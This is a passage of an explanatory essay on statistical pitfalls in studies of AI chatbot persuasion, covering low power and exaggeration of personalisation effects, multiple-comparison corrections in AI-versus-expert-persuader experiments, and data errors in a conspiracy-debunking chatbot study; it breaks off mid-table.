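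In the debates, too, the best estimate for GPT-4 without personal information was a 22 per cent increase over humans, and the data were compatible with one of 77 per cent. Researchers have to test the difference itself, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did.

Salvi and colleagues reported that the effect of personalised GPT-4 "drops below the significance level" on the topics people felt most strongly about. The estimated increase there was still 64 per cent, not far from the overall 81. Those topics made up only a third of the debates, and the interval ran from −15 to +216 per cent, so the result is no evidence that strong opinions protect people from persuasion.

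The corrected article keeps one other claim about personalisation, that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This claim compares two effects of personal information, which appeared to help GPT-4 and hurt human debaters. The published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between these effects, which is the usual threshold for significance. The humans also had to read their opponent's details and work out how to use them within a time limit.

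In the original discussion section, Salvi and colleagues asked why debates with personalised GPT-4 were "significantly more effective" than those with plain GPT-4, since they had found no meaningful difference in how the two wrote. They guessed that personal information changed which issues GPT-4 raised. A simpler possibility is that personalisation made little or no difference to how persuasive GPT-4 was. The correction's list of changes does not include this discussion passage.

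### How much a small study exaggerates

Suppose that personalisation really adds 0.43 percentage points, the estimate from the UK experiments. Suppose also that a team recruits 300 people per group, and that final ratings on a 0 to 100 scale vary by 18 points around what the first ratings predict. These assumptions are meant to resemble a typical small study.

The standard error of the difference between the groups is then 18 × √(2/300), or about 1.5 pp, so an estimate must reach about 2.9 pp to be significant. The true effect is less than a third of the standard error, so the study's power is about 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent false-positive rate.

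Every significant estimate from this study must be at least 6.7 times the size of the true effect, and on average it would be about eight times the size. This average is called the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. About one significant result in five would have the wrong sign, suggesting that personalisation backfires. The table shows how these figures change with sample size.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
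|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 2.9 pp | 8.1 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 1.6 pp | 4.5 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 0.7 pp | 2.1 | under 1% |
| 27,500 | 80% | 0.3 pp | 1.1 | almost none |

Even 5,000 people per group, far more than most teams can afford, would on average double the effect whenever the result was significant. Reaching 80 per cent power takes about 27,500 per group. (The previous section's figure of 29,000 was for 90 per cent power and a spread of 16 points.)

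The problem would be worse in the debates. The working paper's figures imply that changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, or 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With 150 people in each GPT-4 group, a difference between the groups would need to reach about 6.8 pp to be significant. If the true difference were 0.43 pp, a significant result would exaggerate it at least 16 times.

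The calculation depends on the assumed true effect. If the true effect of tailoring in some early experiment was 5 pp, 300 people per group were plenty and the published estimate may be about right, so the calculation can't show that any particular small study was wrong. But a significant result from a small study would look much the same, around 3 pp or more, whether the true effect was 0.5 pp or zero, so readers can't use it to distinguish the two.

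The pooled UK estimate can. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of personalisation at 0.43 pp, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, on top of an effect of 8.5 pp without it. They tried three methods:

- In the first experiment, they gave the model the person's first rating and a written explanation of it.
- In the second, they trained models on conversations that included such information, along with nine further facts such as age, party and trust in AI.
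- In the second and third, they gave the same information to the reward model that picked the most promising reply.

They then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. No single method or experiment showed an effect above 1 pp, so the average does not hide one that worked well. The methods section does not label the pooled analysis as preregistered or exploratory. That matters less than it would for a result near the significance threshold, because the estimate is about four standard errors from zero and the team did not present it as a success for personalisation.

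The small and large studies may therefore not contradict each other. In the debates, an 81 per cent increase in the odds corresponded to a difference of 0.36 points on the five-point scale. At the same ratio, the UK effect of 0.43 pp would raise the odds by about 3 per cent. This is inside the corrected interval of −3 to +128 per cent, which is so wide that the debates would have been compatible with almost any UK result.

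### A conversation or a single message

In the other dispute, the smaller study found nothing and the larger ones found an effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 Americans and one about politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own position, except that people with neutral views could get either side. There were four treatments, with about 300 people in each per experiment:

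- a general message
- a message tailored to the person's demographics and views
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 offered no arguments and asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves.

Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the treatments would grow more persuasive in that order. They based this on the theories that people respond to arguments that fit them and that people change their minds more when they think actively about an argument. Neither prediction held. Nearly all the treatments shifted attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the general message did about as well as the tailored one and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest. Because the team had preregistered the predicted order, it could not later claim to have expected this result.

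In the UK experiments, having a conversation with a model shifted opinion more than reading a 200-word message from it. GPT-4o's message shifted opinion by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with it by 2.94 pp more. GPT-4.5's message shifted opinion by 6.9 pp, and a conversation by 3.60 pp more (p < 0.001 for both differences). Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in their preprint that this "contrasts sharply" with smaller studies, citing Argyle and colleagues.

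Low power is an obvious possible explanation, but a gap of 3 pp is seven times as large as one of 0.43 pp, so detecting it takes only about a forty-ninth of the sample. Assuming the same spread of 18 points, 565 people per group give 80 per cent power to detect the 3 pp gap. Each of the American experiments had about 300 per group, which gives about 55 per cent power, so the chance that both would miss a true 3 pp advantage is about one in five. Combining the two experiments would raise power above 80 per cent.

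Argyle and colleagues wrote that their design could reliably detect differences of 2 pp, and an analysis after the experiments put the limit at about 1.5 pp. The 2 pp figure is right if the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points instead of 18. That is plausible, because each score was the average of three questions that people answered twice within a short survey. With the smaller standard deviation, each experiment would almost certainly have detected a 3 pp advantage. Argyle and colleagues then used their statistical power to argue that any real difference must be very small, which is the reasoning Hoenig and Heisey warned against. A confidence interval for the difference between the conversation and the general message would have shown directly how large that difference could plausibly be.

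Another possibility is that all the effects in the American experiments were weaker, including those of the messages. GPT-4's general message moved people about half as much as the messages in the UK did. In the UK, conversations were about 50 per cent more persuasive than messages. (Hackenburg and colleagues give 41 per cent for GPT-4o, although the 2.94 pp advantage is 48 per cent of the messages' 6.1 pp effect.) If conversation had the same proportional advantage in the United States, the gap would have been only 1 to 2 pp, which is around the limit of what Argyle and colleagues said they could detect. With a standard deviation of 18 points, finding a gap of 1.5 pp would take about 2,260 people per group.

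Statistical power may explain part of the conflict, but only if something else had already made the effects smaller. The choice of topics may have done so. Immigration and school politics divide American parties, whereas the UK team chose its first ten issues for moderate public support and later added hundreds of less familiar ones. Argyle and colleagues also found that the single messages were sometimes more persuasive than the conversations, which would be somewhat surprising if conversation had an undetected advantage.

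The conversations had similar numbers of turns, six in the American study and seven in the UK one on average, but the UK ones lasted nine minutes, while Argyle and colleagues estimated that their treatments took anywhere from seconds to a few minutes. The UK models were told to use one of eight strategies, including the one that asked for facts and evidence, whereas GPT-4 in the American study was told to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. GPT-4 was also an older model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the advantage of conversation with only two models, both from OpenAI, so they could not say whether earlier models had it too.

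The American comparison also mixed the effect of conversation with that of personalisation, because GPT-4 received the participant's background in both conversational treatments but not when it wrote the general message. Comparing the conversations with the tailored message is fairer, since GPT-4 had personal details in both cases, and this comparison led to the same conclusion.

Models and instructions can produce conflicts of this kind. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the exact wording of the UK team's most successful instruction, which was to argue with facts and evidence, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 American participants. The outcome was the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so the results are not comparable with effects on a 0 to 100 scale.

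| Model | Effect with a plain instruction | Effect with the instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

The standard errors are a little over 1 point, so the three small gains could be chance. The loss for GPT-4.1 is less likely to be. In the UK study, the same instruction had worked especially well with two other OpenAI models. The two large studies disagree, and more participants in either would not have settled the matter. The UK result was precise for the models and issues it covered, but it did not generalise to GPT-4.1 arguing with Americans about the minimum wage and immigration.

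Chen and colleagues also found that their chatbots were more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, with effects on immigration of 20 points and 13.5 points respectively. This is consistent with conversation being more persuasive, but the two treatments also differed in who made the arguments, how long the treatment lasted and whether people watched or read.

To separate the explanations, a team could randomly assign people to a message or a conversation, and randomise the model, the instructions and how divisive the issue is. An ordinary research grant could cover 565 people per group for each comparison of interest. Showing that the advantage of conversation differs between models or issues would require a larger sample, for the reasons Gelman gives about interactions.

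### Tailoring that the large experiments left out

Believers in personalisation can reasonably reply that Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 pp covers only certain facts about people, used in certain ways, in one conversation of a few minutes. Argyle and colleagues, who also found no benefit, wrote that personalisation might still work with hard-to-obtain background information, repeated contact over time, or a human persuader whose knowledge of the other person creates a bond. Salvi and colleagues suggested that personality and moral values would be more useful to a persuader than demographics, and that better instructions would also help.

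The benefit of personalisation may look small in a conversation because someone who argues with a chatbot about net zero will usually say what bothers them, and the chatbot can respond to that with or without a profile. The UK comparison measured what a profile adds to this. It did not compare a chatbot that adapts to people with one that ignores them. Part of the advantage of conversation over messages might itself come from tailoring.

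The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that asking whether personalisation works is not very useful. A persuader who knows something about you can always ignore it, so the best personalised message can never be worse than the best general one. On this view, researchers should ask which kind of personalisation works best and by how much.

The logic holds for an ideal persuader but not for an actual model, which may use the information badly by relying on a stereotype or on data about the wrong person. Caffier and colleagues found that a wrong profile reduces persuasion. The survey describes an experiment in which simulations of users predicted that a personalised chatbot would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but with real people it made no significant difference compared with an unpersonalised one.

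The right question is still how much personalisation helps. Someone can always propose a personality trait or prompt that nobody has tried, so no number of null results can rule out the claim that personalisation may work under other conditions. To make that claim testable, those who expect large benefits would have to name the condition and the effect size in advance. If they expected tailoring by personality to add at least 1 pp to a good general argument, a preregistered experiment would need about 5,100 people per group on the assumptions above.

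## Testing many comparisons: AI against expert human persuaders

A team that keeps trying new traits and prompts will eventually find one that seems to make a chatbot more persuasive, even if none of them does. A search for a person who can out-argue an AI can produce the same kind of false positive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders and also estimated how well individual persuaders did. Their main results would remain statistically significant under almost any correction for the number of tests, but whether some of the smaller ones do depends on the correction used.

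### Four experiments with human opponents

Several members of the team had also worked on the 77,000-response study. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

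- In Study 1, AI competed against ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters.
- In Study 2, debaters tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The team also tested a slower AI, limited to the debaters' own pace of about 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.
- In Study 3, AI competed against 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.
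- In Study 4, 18 canvassers and an AI asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The first three experiments measured agreement with ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans when it could write at its normal speed and length. The coached debaters matched only the slower AI, which made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

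The table gives the results for canvassers from the paper's June version, which the team revised in November.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: AI against canvassers | 5.9 pp | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Agreement: canvassers against control | 6.9 pp | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Donation: AI against canvassers | 10.8p | 6.4 to 15.1 |
| Donation: AI against control | 17.2p | 11.3 to 23.1 |
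| Donation: canvassers against control | 6.4p | 0.0 to 12.8 |

The June abstract described AI as "nearly 3x" as effective as the canvassers at raising donations, and the revised one gives "more than 3x". The difference of 10.8 pence is a better summary, because the canvassers' own effect is so uncertain that the ratio is unstable. If AI raised 10.8 pence more than the canvassers, it was 1.9 times as effective if they raised 12 pence and nearly 12 times as effective if they raised 1 penny.

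Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts that AI robustly outperformed the experts in these experiments but thinks the donation study overstates its result. Participants were giving away fractions of a pound, which may tell us little about larger donations, and no statistical correction can fix that problem.

### Two kinds of correction

Every extra test is another chance of a false positive, so researchers often apply a correction across a group of tests, called a family. They can limit either the familywise error rate, which is the probability of getting any false positive in the family, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

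Suppose a team compares an AI with human persuaders on five policies and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.038 and 0.30. Without a correction, four are significant. There are three common ways to correct them:

- **Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.01.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on. It stops at the first one that fails.
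- **Benjamini-Hochberg** compares the smallest with 1 × 0.05/5, the next with 2 × 0.05/5 and so on. It finds the largest p-value that passes and keeps that result and every one with a smaller p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01: keep | 0.01: keep | 0.01: keep |
| 0.012 | 0.01: drop | 0.0125: keep | 0.02: keep |
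| 0.021 | 0.01: drop | 0.0167: drop | 0.03: keep |
| 0.038 | 0.01: drop | 0.025: drop | 0.04: keep |
| 0.30 | 0.01: drop | 0.05: drop | 0.05: drop |

One result remains significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of any false positive to 5 per cent, and Holm never keeps fewer results, so there is rarely a reason to prefer Bonferroni apart from its simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg guarantees only that, across many studies with independent tests, false positives would make up at most 5 per cent of a study's significant results on average. The share in any one study could be much higher, and would be a quarter here if one of the four results were false.

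Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, illustrated their method with a trial of two treatments for heart attacks in 421 patients. In one set of 15 comparisons, three results were significant under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. Their method added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095.

They argued that the right method depends on how much damage one mistake would do. If a campaign tests ten chatbots and chooses one that beats its leaflet, that result could be a false positive, so the campaign should use Holm. If it tests one chatbot on ten outcomes and finds improvements on eight, one false positive among them would probably not change its decision, so Benjamini-Hochberg is enough.

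### Fourteen moderators

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 prespecified moderators, which are characteristics that might make an effect larger or smaller. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 51 per cent chance of at least one result significant at the 5 per cent level. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, two remained significant. At a 5 per cent false discovery rate, both must have had p-values of at most 2 × 0.05/14, or about 0.007.

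The other twelve moderators may still matter. Moderators are tested as interactions, which take much larger samples to detect than average effects do, and correcting for multiple comparisons increases the required sample further.

Even when the correction makes no difference, the tests can provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the donation experiment, participants rated their partner on 14 items about possible reasons for giving, such as whether the partner had stirred their emotions or explained what a donation would achieve. AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14, each with p below 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg would keep every result, because its threshold for the largest p-value is 0.05. But the team had told the AI to use only one strategy, explaining what donations achieve, and it still scored higher for the six strategies it had no instruction to use. It may have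 used them anyway, or participants who liked their partner may have given high marks for everything, in which case the 14 items mostly measured the same thing.

Subgroup comparisons can also mislead when researchers define the subgroups by something that happened after random assignment. AI increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points, and donors in the AI group gave 12.9 pence more on average than donors in the canvasser group. Only the first figure compares randomly assigned groups, because AI also changed who donated. If AI persuaded reluctant people to give a few pence, their small donations would lower the AI group's average. Comparing average donations across everyone, including people who gave nothing, avoids this problem.

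### The best of 318 persuaders

A group average could hide a few exceptional people who are better than AI, so the team calculated 318 estimates for individual persuaders. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, three were significantly better than AI. If every persuader had been exactly as good as AI, about 16 would have appeared significantly better by chance in a one-sided test for outperforming AI at the 5 per cent level, and about eight in the usual two-sided test. Chance is therefore enough to explain the three results.

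That does not prove that nobody can beat AI. Suppose a canvasser has 53 conversations and, as in earlier examples, people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points around what their first ratings predict. The canvasser's score then has a standard error of about 2.5 pp. A canvasser who was truly 3 pp better than AI would get a significant result less than a quarter of the time.

Errors that large also inflate the best persuader's raw score. If all 19 canvassers had the same true effect of 6.9 pp, chance would lift the highest score to about 11.5 pp on average, close to AI's 12.8 pp in the same experiment. Someone who looked only at the top of the ranking might conclude that one canvasser had nearly matched AI.

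Shrinkage, also called partial pooling, corrects for this by moving each score towards the group average. A simple version is:

estimate = group average + w × (raw score − group average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the persuaders' true effects, σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and n is the persuader's number of conversations. If τ is 3 pp, a canvasser with 53 conversations has a w of 0.6, so a raw score of 13 pp in a group averaging 7 pp becomes 10.6 pp. The same score from ten conversations has a w of 0.22 and becomes 8.3 pp, because an estimate based on less data is pulled closer to the group average.

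Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend multilevel models instead of the usual corrections. Their example is a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. Seven sites had significant effects before correction, five after Bonferroni and six after a false discovery rate correction. These corrections change which results count as significant without changing the estimates. A multilevel model adjusts the estimates by analysing all the sites together, so a site with few babies is less likely to show the largest effect by chance.

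Shrinkage underrates a persuader who really is exceptional. The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve around the group average, so it treats part of a rare talent as luck. The remedy is to give that person more conversations. The team had done something similar before Study 1, by picking tournament winners and then testing them on new people. Luck probably inflated the winners' tournament scores, but it does not carry over to their results against AI. (Cross-fitting, which the 77,000-response study used to choose the best settings, works for the same reason.) Still, a noisy tournament selects some lucky people along with the skilled ones, so its winners may not have been the best laypeople available.

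### Nineteen canvassers and a thousand conversations

The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders, which meant about 53 per canvasser. Some canvassers are better than others, so conversations with the same canvasser tend to have similar results, a pattern statisticians call clustering. If one canvasser held all 1,000 conversations, the experiment would give a precise measure of that person's skill but little information about canvassers in general.

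With the same numbers as above, the standard error for the average of 1,000 independent conversations is 18/√1,000, or about 0.6 pp. But the canvassers' true effects also vary, with a standard deviation of 3 pp in this example. Sampling only 19 canvassers therefore adds a standard error of 3/√19, or about 0.7 pp. The combined standard error is about 0.9 pp, so an analysis that ignored clustering would report an interval about a third too narrow. More conversations with the same canvassers would not bring the standard error below about 0.7 pp.

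Hackenburg and colleagues therefore included a random intercept for each persuader, which lets each persuader do better or worse than their group's average. The model estimates how much these intercepts vary and widens the interval around the group's average accordingly. In Studies 1 to 3, it also included a random intercept for each participant, because participants could take part up to five times.

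The team did not analyze the partner ratings in the donation experiment this way. It used Welch's t-test, which treats every conversation as independent, although 18 canvassers conducted all the human conversations. The resulting confidence intervals are probably too narrow. This is unlikely to matter for the largest differences, of 10 to 15 points, but it could matter for the smaller ones.

Random intercepts account for chance differences between these 19 canvassers and 19 similar ones. They cannot show how canvassers from other firms would do, or how these 19 would do on a doorstep, where they could see the other person and would not have to type. The AI result is similarly limited because the donation experiment used only one model, Claude Opus 4.6, with one set of instructions. The team chose that model because it had done best in the earlier studies, but testing it on new people kept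 any luck in those studies from inflating the new result.

Researchers sometimes expect random intercepts to do more than this. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a preregistered study of how people and language models interpret scientific generalisations, applied no correction for multiple tests, partly because its models included random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read, a choice it supports by citing Gelman and colleagues. Those random effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but they shrink a difference between groups, such as scientists and laypeople, only if the model also treats the group differences as draws from a common distribution. Likewise, the intercepts for persuaders shrink the scores of individual canvassers but do not correct the comparison between canvassers and AI.

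### Who decides what counts as a family?

Researchers must decide for themselves which tests to correct together as a family, and the decision can change the result. Suppose a family has ten tests, and one has a p-value of 0.04. If the other nine p-values are large, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for that test is 0.005 and the result fails. If the other nine are tiny because their effects were obvious all along, the threshold is 0.05 and the result passes. A team could make a weak finding significant by grouping it with strong ones, so it should define its families before it sees the data.

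*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, sensibly treats tests as a family if the researchers "could have chosen a winner" from among them. The study compared several interventions with the same baseline and applied the Holm correction to those comparisons, because any of them could have become the headline result. It left its main comparison uncorrected because the researchers had committed to it before the run.

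Hackenburg and colleagues similarly treated each planned comparison between AI and a group of humans as its own family and did not adjust it for multiple testing. By the same logic, multiple testing is a concern for the 14 moderators and the 318 persuaders, because anyone could search them for a surprising result.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that researchers often correct for multiple testing when they should not. In his example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics, and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. If the researcher wants to claim a difference in at least one subject, a false positive on any of the three tests would make the claim wrong, and the false-positive rate rises to 14 per cent. But a claim about biology depends only on the biology test. That test has a 5 per cent false-positive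 rate however many other subjects the researcher tests, so correcting it would only reduce power.

Rubin is right about the arithmetic, but his argument assumes that researchers would give each result the same attention whatever it showed. Benjamini and Hochberg started from the observation that researchers tend to emphasise significant results. If a team tests 14 moderators and puts only the two significant ones in its abstract, readers see results that were selected for their significance, even if the text discusses each moderator separately. A planned comparison avoids this problem if the team must report it whatever the result.

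Another reason the claim that AI beat every group of humans needs no correction for multiple comparisons is that AI must win all of them for the claim to be true, so each additional group makes it harder to support. A correction would be necessary to claim that at least one group of humans had beaten AI, because each additional group would be another chance of a lucky win.

The main results do not depend on this debate. AI's advantage over the canvassers was about seven standard errors on attitudes and nearly five on donations, so both would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tests. The evidence that the canvassers themselves increased donations is weaker, with a p-value of 0.048. If that test is grouped with the other two donation comparisons, both of which had p-values below 0.001, the effect is not significant under Bonferroni but is significant under Holm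 and Benjamini-Hochberg. The choice of method shouldn't much change a reader's confidence that the canvassers raised money. The interval, from almost nothing to 12.8 pence, is more informative than whether the effect passes a given correction. The team has published its data and code, so readers can apply corrections to other groups of tests.

### Dropout and the follow-up

In each experiment, between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of participants left after being matched with a partner but before giving a final answer. In Studies 1 and 2, fewer people left the AI and control groups, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The rates did not differ detectably between groups in Studies 3 and 4.

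The team checked this with Lee bounds, which discard enough people from the group with less dropout to make the rates equal. Suppose 3 per cent leave the AI group and 6 per cent leave the human group. The researchers would then discard about 3 per cent of the remaining AI group. Discarding the people with the highest final ratings gives the lower bound on AI's advantage, and discarding those with the lowest gives the upper bound. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 18 points, the lower bound would be about 1.3 pp below the original estimate. In the actual data, AI stayed ahead even at the lower bound.

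This method assumes that anyone who would stay in a conversation with a human would also stay in one with an AI. Both the method and the dropout rates exclude people who were never paired with a partner, which would matter if people waiting for a human gave up more often than people waiting for an AI.

The November revision added a follow-up from September 2026, at least three and a half months after the conversations. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded, and the team could no longer detect an effect on donations. In the 77,000-response study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, but that study used different models and issues.

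The team did not preregister the follow-up, but this is less worrying because the result did not make AI look more powerful. The small remaining effect makes it hard to tell whether AI's advantage over humans lasts. If the 5.9 pp advantage over canvassers shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.9 pp. Detecting a difference that small with 90 per cent power would take about 8,400 conversations per group, even before allowing for the small number of canvassers.

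## The chatbot that debunked conspiracy theories and the journal's expression of concern

Persuasive effects usually fade, as AI's did in that follow-up. The best-known exception is an experiment in which talking to a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, on a reported 2,190 American believers. *Science* published the article on 13 September 2024, and less than two years later it warned readers about problems with the data and analysis.

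### Three rounds with a believer

Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). A computer then assigned 60 per cent of participants to the treatment group and 40 per cent to the control group.

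In the treatment group, the model received the person's description and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. In the control group, the model talked with people about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Conversations lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

| | Study 1 (January 2024) | Study 2 (February and March 2024) |
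|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief after debunking | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief in the control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between the groups | 16.8 points (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7) |

The control group is especially important here because the researchers selected people for their high first ratings. Some of those ratings will have been high partly by chance and would have fallen the second time regardless of what happened in between, an effect called regression to the mean. The control group's ratings fell only slightly, which indicates that this effect explains little of the result.

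The team contacted the Study 1 participants again after ten days and two months. Belief in the treatment group changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. This is a convincing null result because it rules out a rebound of more than about 2 points among the people who answered. Nearly a third did not answer, but if all of them had returned to their original beliefs and everyone else had kept the full effect, the average effect would still be about 11 points.

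### What the team had planned

Costello and colleagues preregistered all three rounds of data collection (Study 2 had two), including a target of 1,000 people for Study 1 and criteria for excluding participants. They disclosed several departures from these plans, including that Study 1 used data from 75 people in a pilot run before registration. Its result is therefore not purely confirmatory, though excluding those people did not change it qualitatively.

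The researchers also dropped some secondary measures from Study 2 after collecting the data. One was a question about whether people would join a protest, which didn't specify the protest's side. Another was whether people would sign a petition that GPT-4 Turbo had written to oppose their own theory. Crowd workers checked 404 of these petitions and judged that only 199 opposed the theory. Someone who believed that the government was hiding aliens, for example, might be asked to sign a call for more openness about aliens. Discarding outcomes after the fact is a classic researcher degree of freedom, but these measures were clearly flawed, and belief in the theory was the main outcome throughout.

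### From a prize to a warning

The team posted its data in August 2024, so outsiders could examine the work from the start. Dollman (2025) describes *Debunkbot Analysis*, which appeared on 9 January 2025, as a replication, but he did not use the posted dataset. He analysed new data, which Costello had given him, from visitors to a public website with a version of the chatbot. After the conversation, 61 per cent of visitors were less certain of their theory, 23 per cent were unchanged and 17 per cent were more certain. There was no control group, and 68 per cent of those who gave a party leaned Democratic or were Democrats. The figures are compatible with the original finding but add little evidence for it, and nothing suggests that Dollman's work led to the discovery of the errors.

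In February 2026, the association that publishes *Science* gave the article its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. A few months later the authors told the journal that something was wrong, and the next month it issued an expression of concern (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Such a notice warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. The expression of concern probably appeared in June, since Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news item dated 13 June, called it recent.

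The journal's communications director summarised the notice (Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). She listed two problems:

- The published analysis code did not apply the screening criteria in the same way as the manuscript described them.
- The public dataset contained "extraneous spliced rows" because of an error in the code that merged files.

Phelan did not explain how the splicing happened. It commonly happens when two files are joined by participant number and someone appears twice in both. The join then produces four rows for that person, two of which combine answers from different attempts. The corrected dataset includes a table of repeated attempts, so some people had entered the survey more than once. If splicing attached one person's ratings to another's treatment, it would tend to make the groups look more alike, weakening the apparent effect.

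The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data. They reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that no finding or conclusion would change.

It is unclear who found the errors. Retraction Watch and Sina credited the authors, but Phelan wrote that the authors "were later made aware" of inconsistencies that made some published values hard to reproduce. That sounds as if someone else had tried to reproduce them.

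### Counting the participants

Readers could have found some inconsistencies in the accepted manuscript without opening the data. For Study 1, the manuscript starts with 1,190 people and lists how many the researchers lost or excluded at each step. Subtracting these leaves 753, but the reported sample is 774. For Study 2, the reported sample is 1,553, but the numbers of men, women and people of other genders add up to 1,407.

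That second gap probably arose because 1,553 is the number of people before an exclusion and 1,407 is the number after it. The researchers wrote that they had excluded everyone who did not say that the AI had summarised their theory accurately. The share who did say so was 90.6 per cent, and 1,407 is 90.6 per cent of 1,553.

The follow-up figures are also inconsistent. The dropout rate at ten days implies that Study 1 started with about 748 people, whereas the rate at two months implies 774. The manuscript also omits a minus sign, giving the change in belief after ten days as 0.63 when the midpoint of its interval is −0.63. These may not be the problems that reached *Science*, and none of them threatens the main result, but reviewers could have found them.

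The authors posted corrected data on 29 September 2026, in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

| People included | Accepted manuscript, 2024 | Correction, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Both | 2,327 by addition; 2,190 in the abstract | 2,094 |
| Both, with ratings before and after the conversation | | 2,044 |

The revised abstract replaces 2,190 with 2,044 and still reports a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. A separate package from the authors lists the estimates that changed and includes corrected figures and new supplementary materials. This suggests a correction rather than a retraction, but the data record does not show whether *Science* has finished its evaluation.

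A change of this size could hardly have overturned the result. Suppose the average effect among 2,190 people was 14 points, and the correction removed 146 people whose average effect was an implausible 40 points. The average effect among the remaining 2,044 would still be 12.1 points.

The correction also reveals a difference between the article and its code. Costello and colleagues wrote that they had used robust standard errors, which allow answers to vary more in one group than in the other. According to the data record, the original code used ordinary standard errors, which assume equal variation. The correction still uses ordinary ones. Opinions probably varied more after a debunking conversation than after a chat about dogs. If so, ordinary standard errors would make the intervals slightly too wide, because the treatment group was also larger. Either way, both effects are about ten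 standard errors from zero.

### Who is left out, and when

Researchers exclude people for good reasons. Someone who pastes in nonsense, for example, reveals nothing about persuasion. The main concern is whether the exclusion depends on anything that happened after random assignment.

Suppose 200 people believe in a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot has no effect on their belief. Half are open-minded and will rate their belief at 70 afterwards, and half are committed and will rate it at 90. Random assignment puts 50 of each kind in both groups. After the conversations, the researchers drop anyone who gave only one-word replies, assuming they weren't paying attention. In the treatment group, 20 committed believers replied this way because the chatbot annoyed them. Nobody did in the control group, where the conversations were about dogs.

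| | Treatment group | Control group | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
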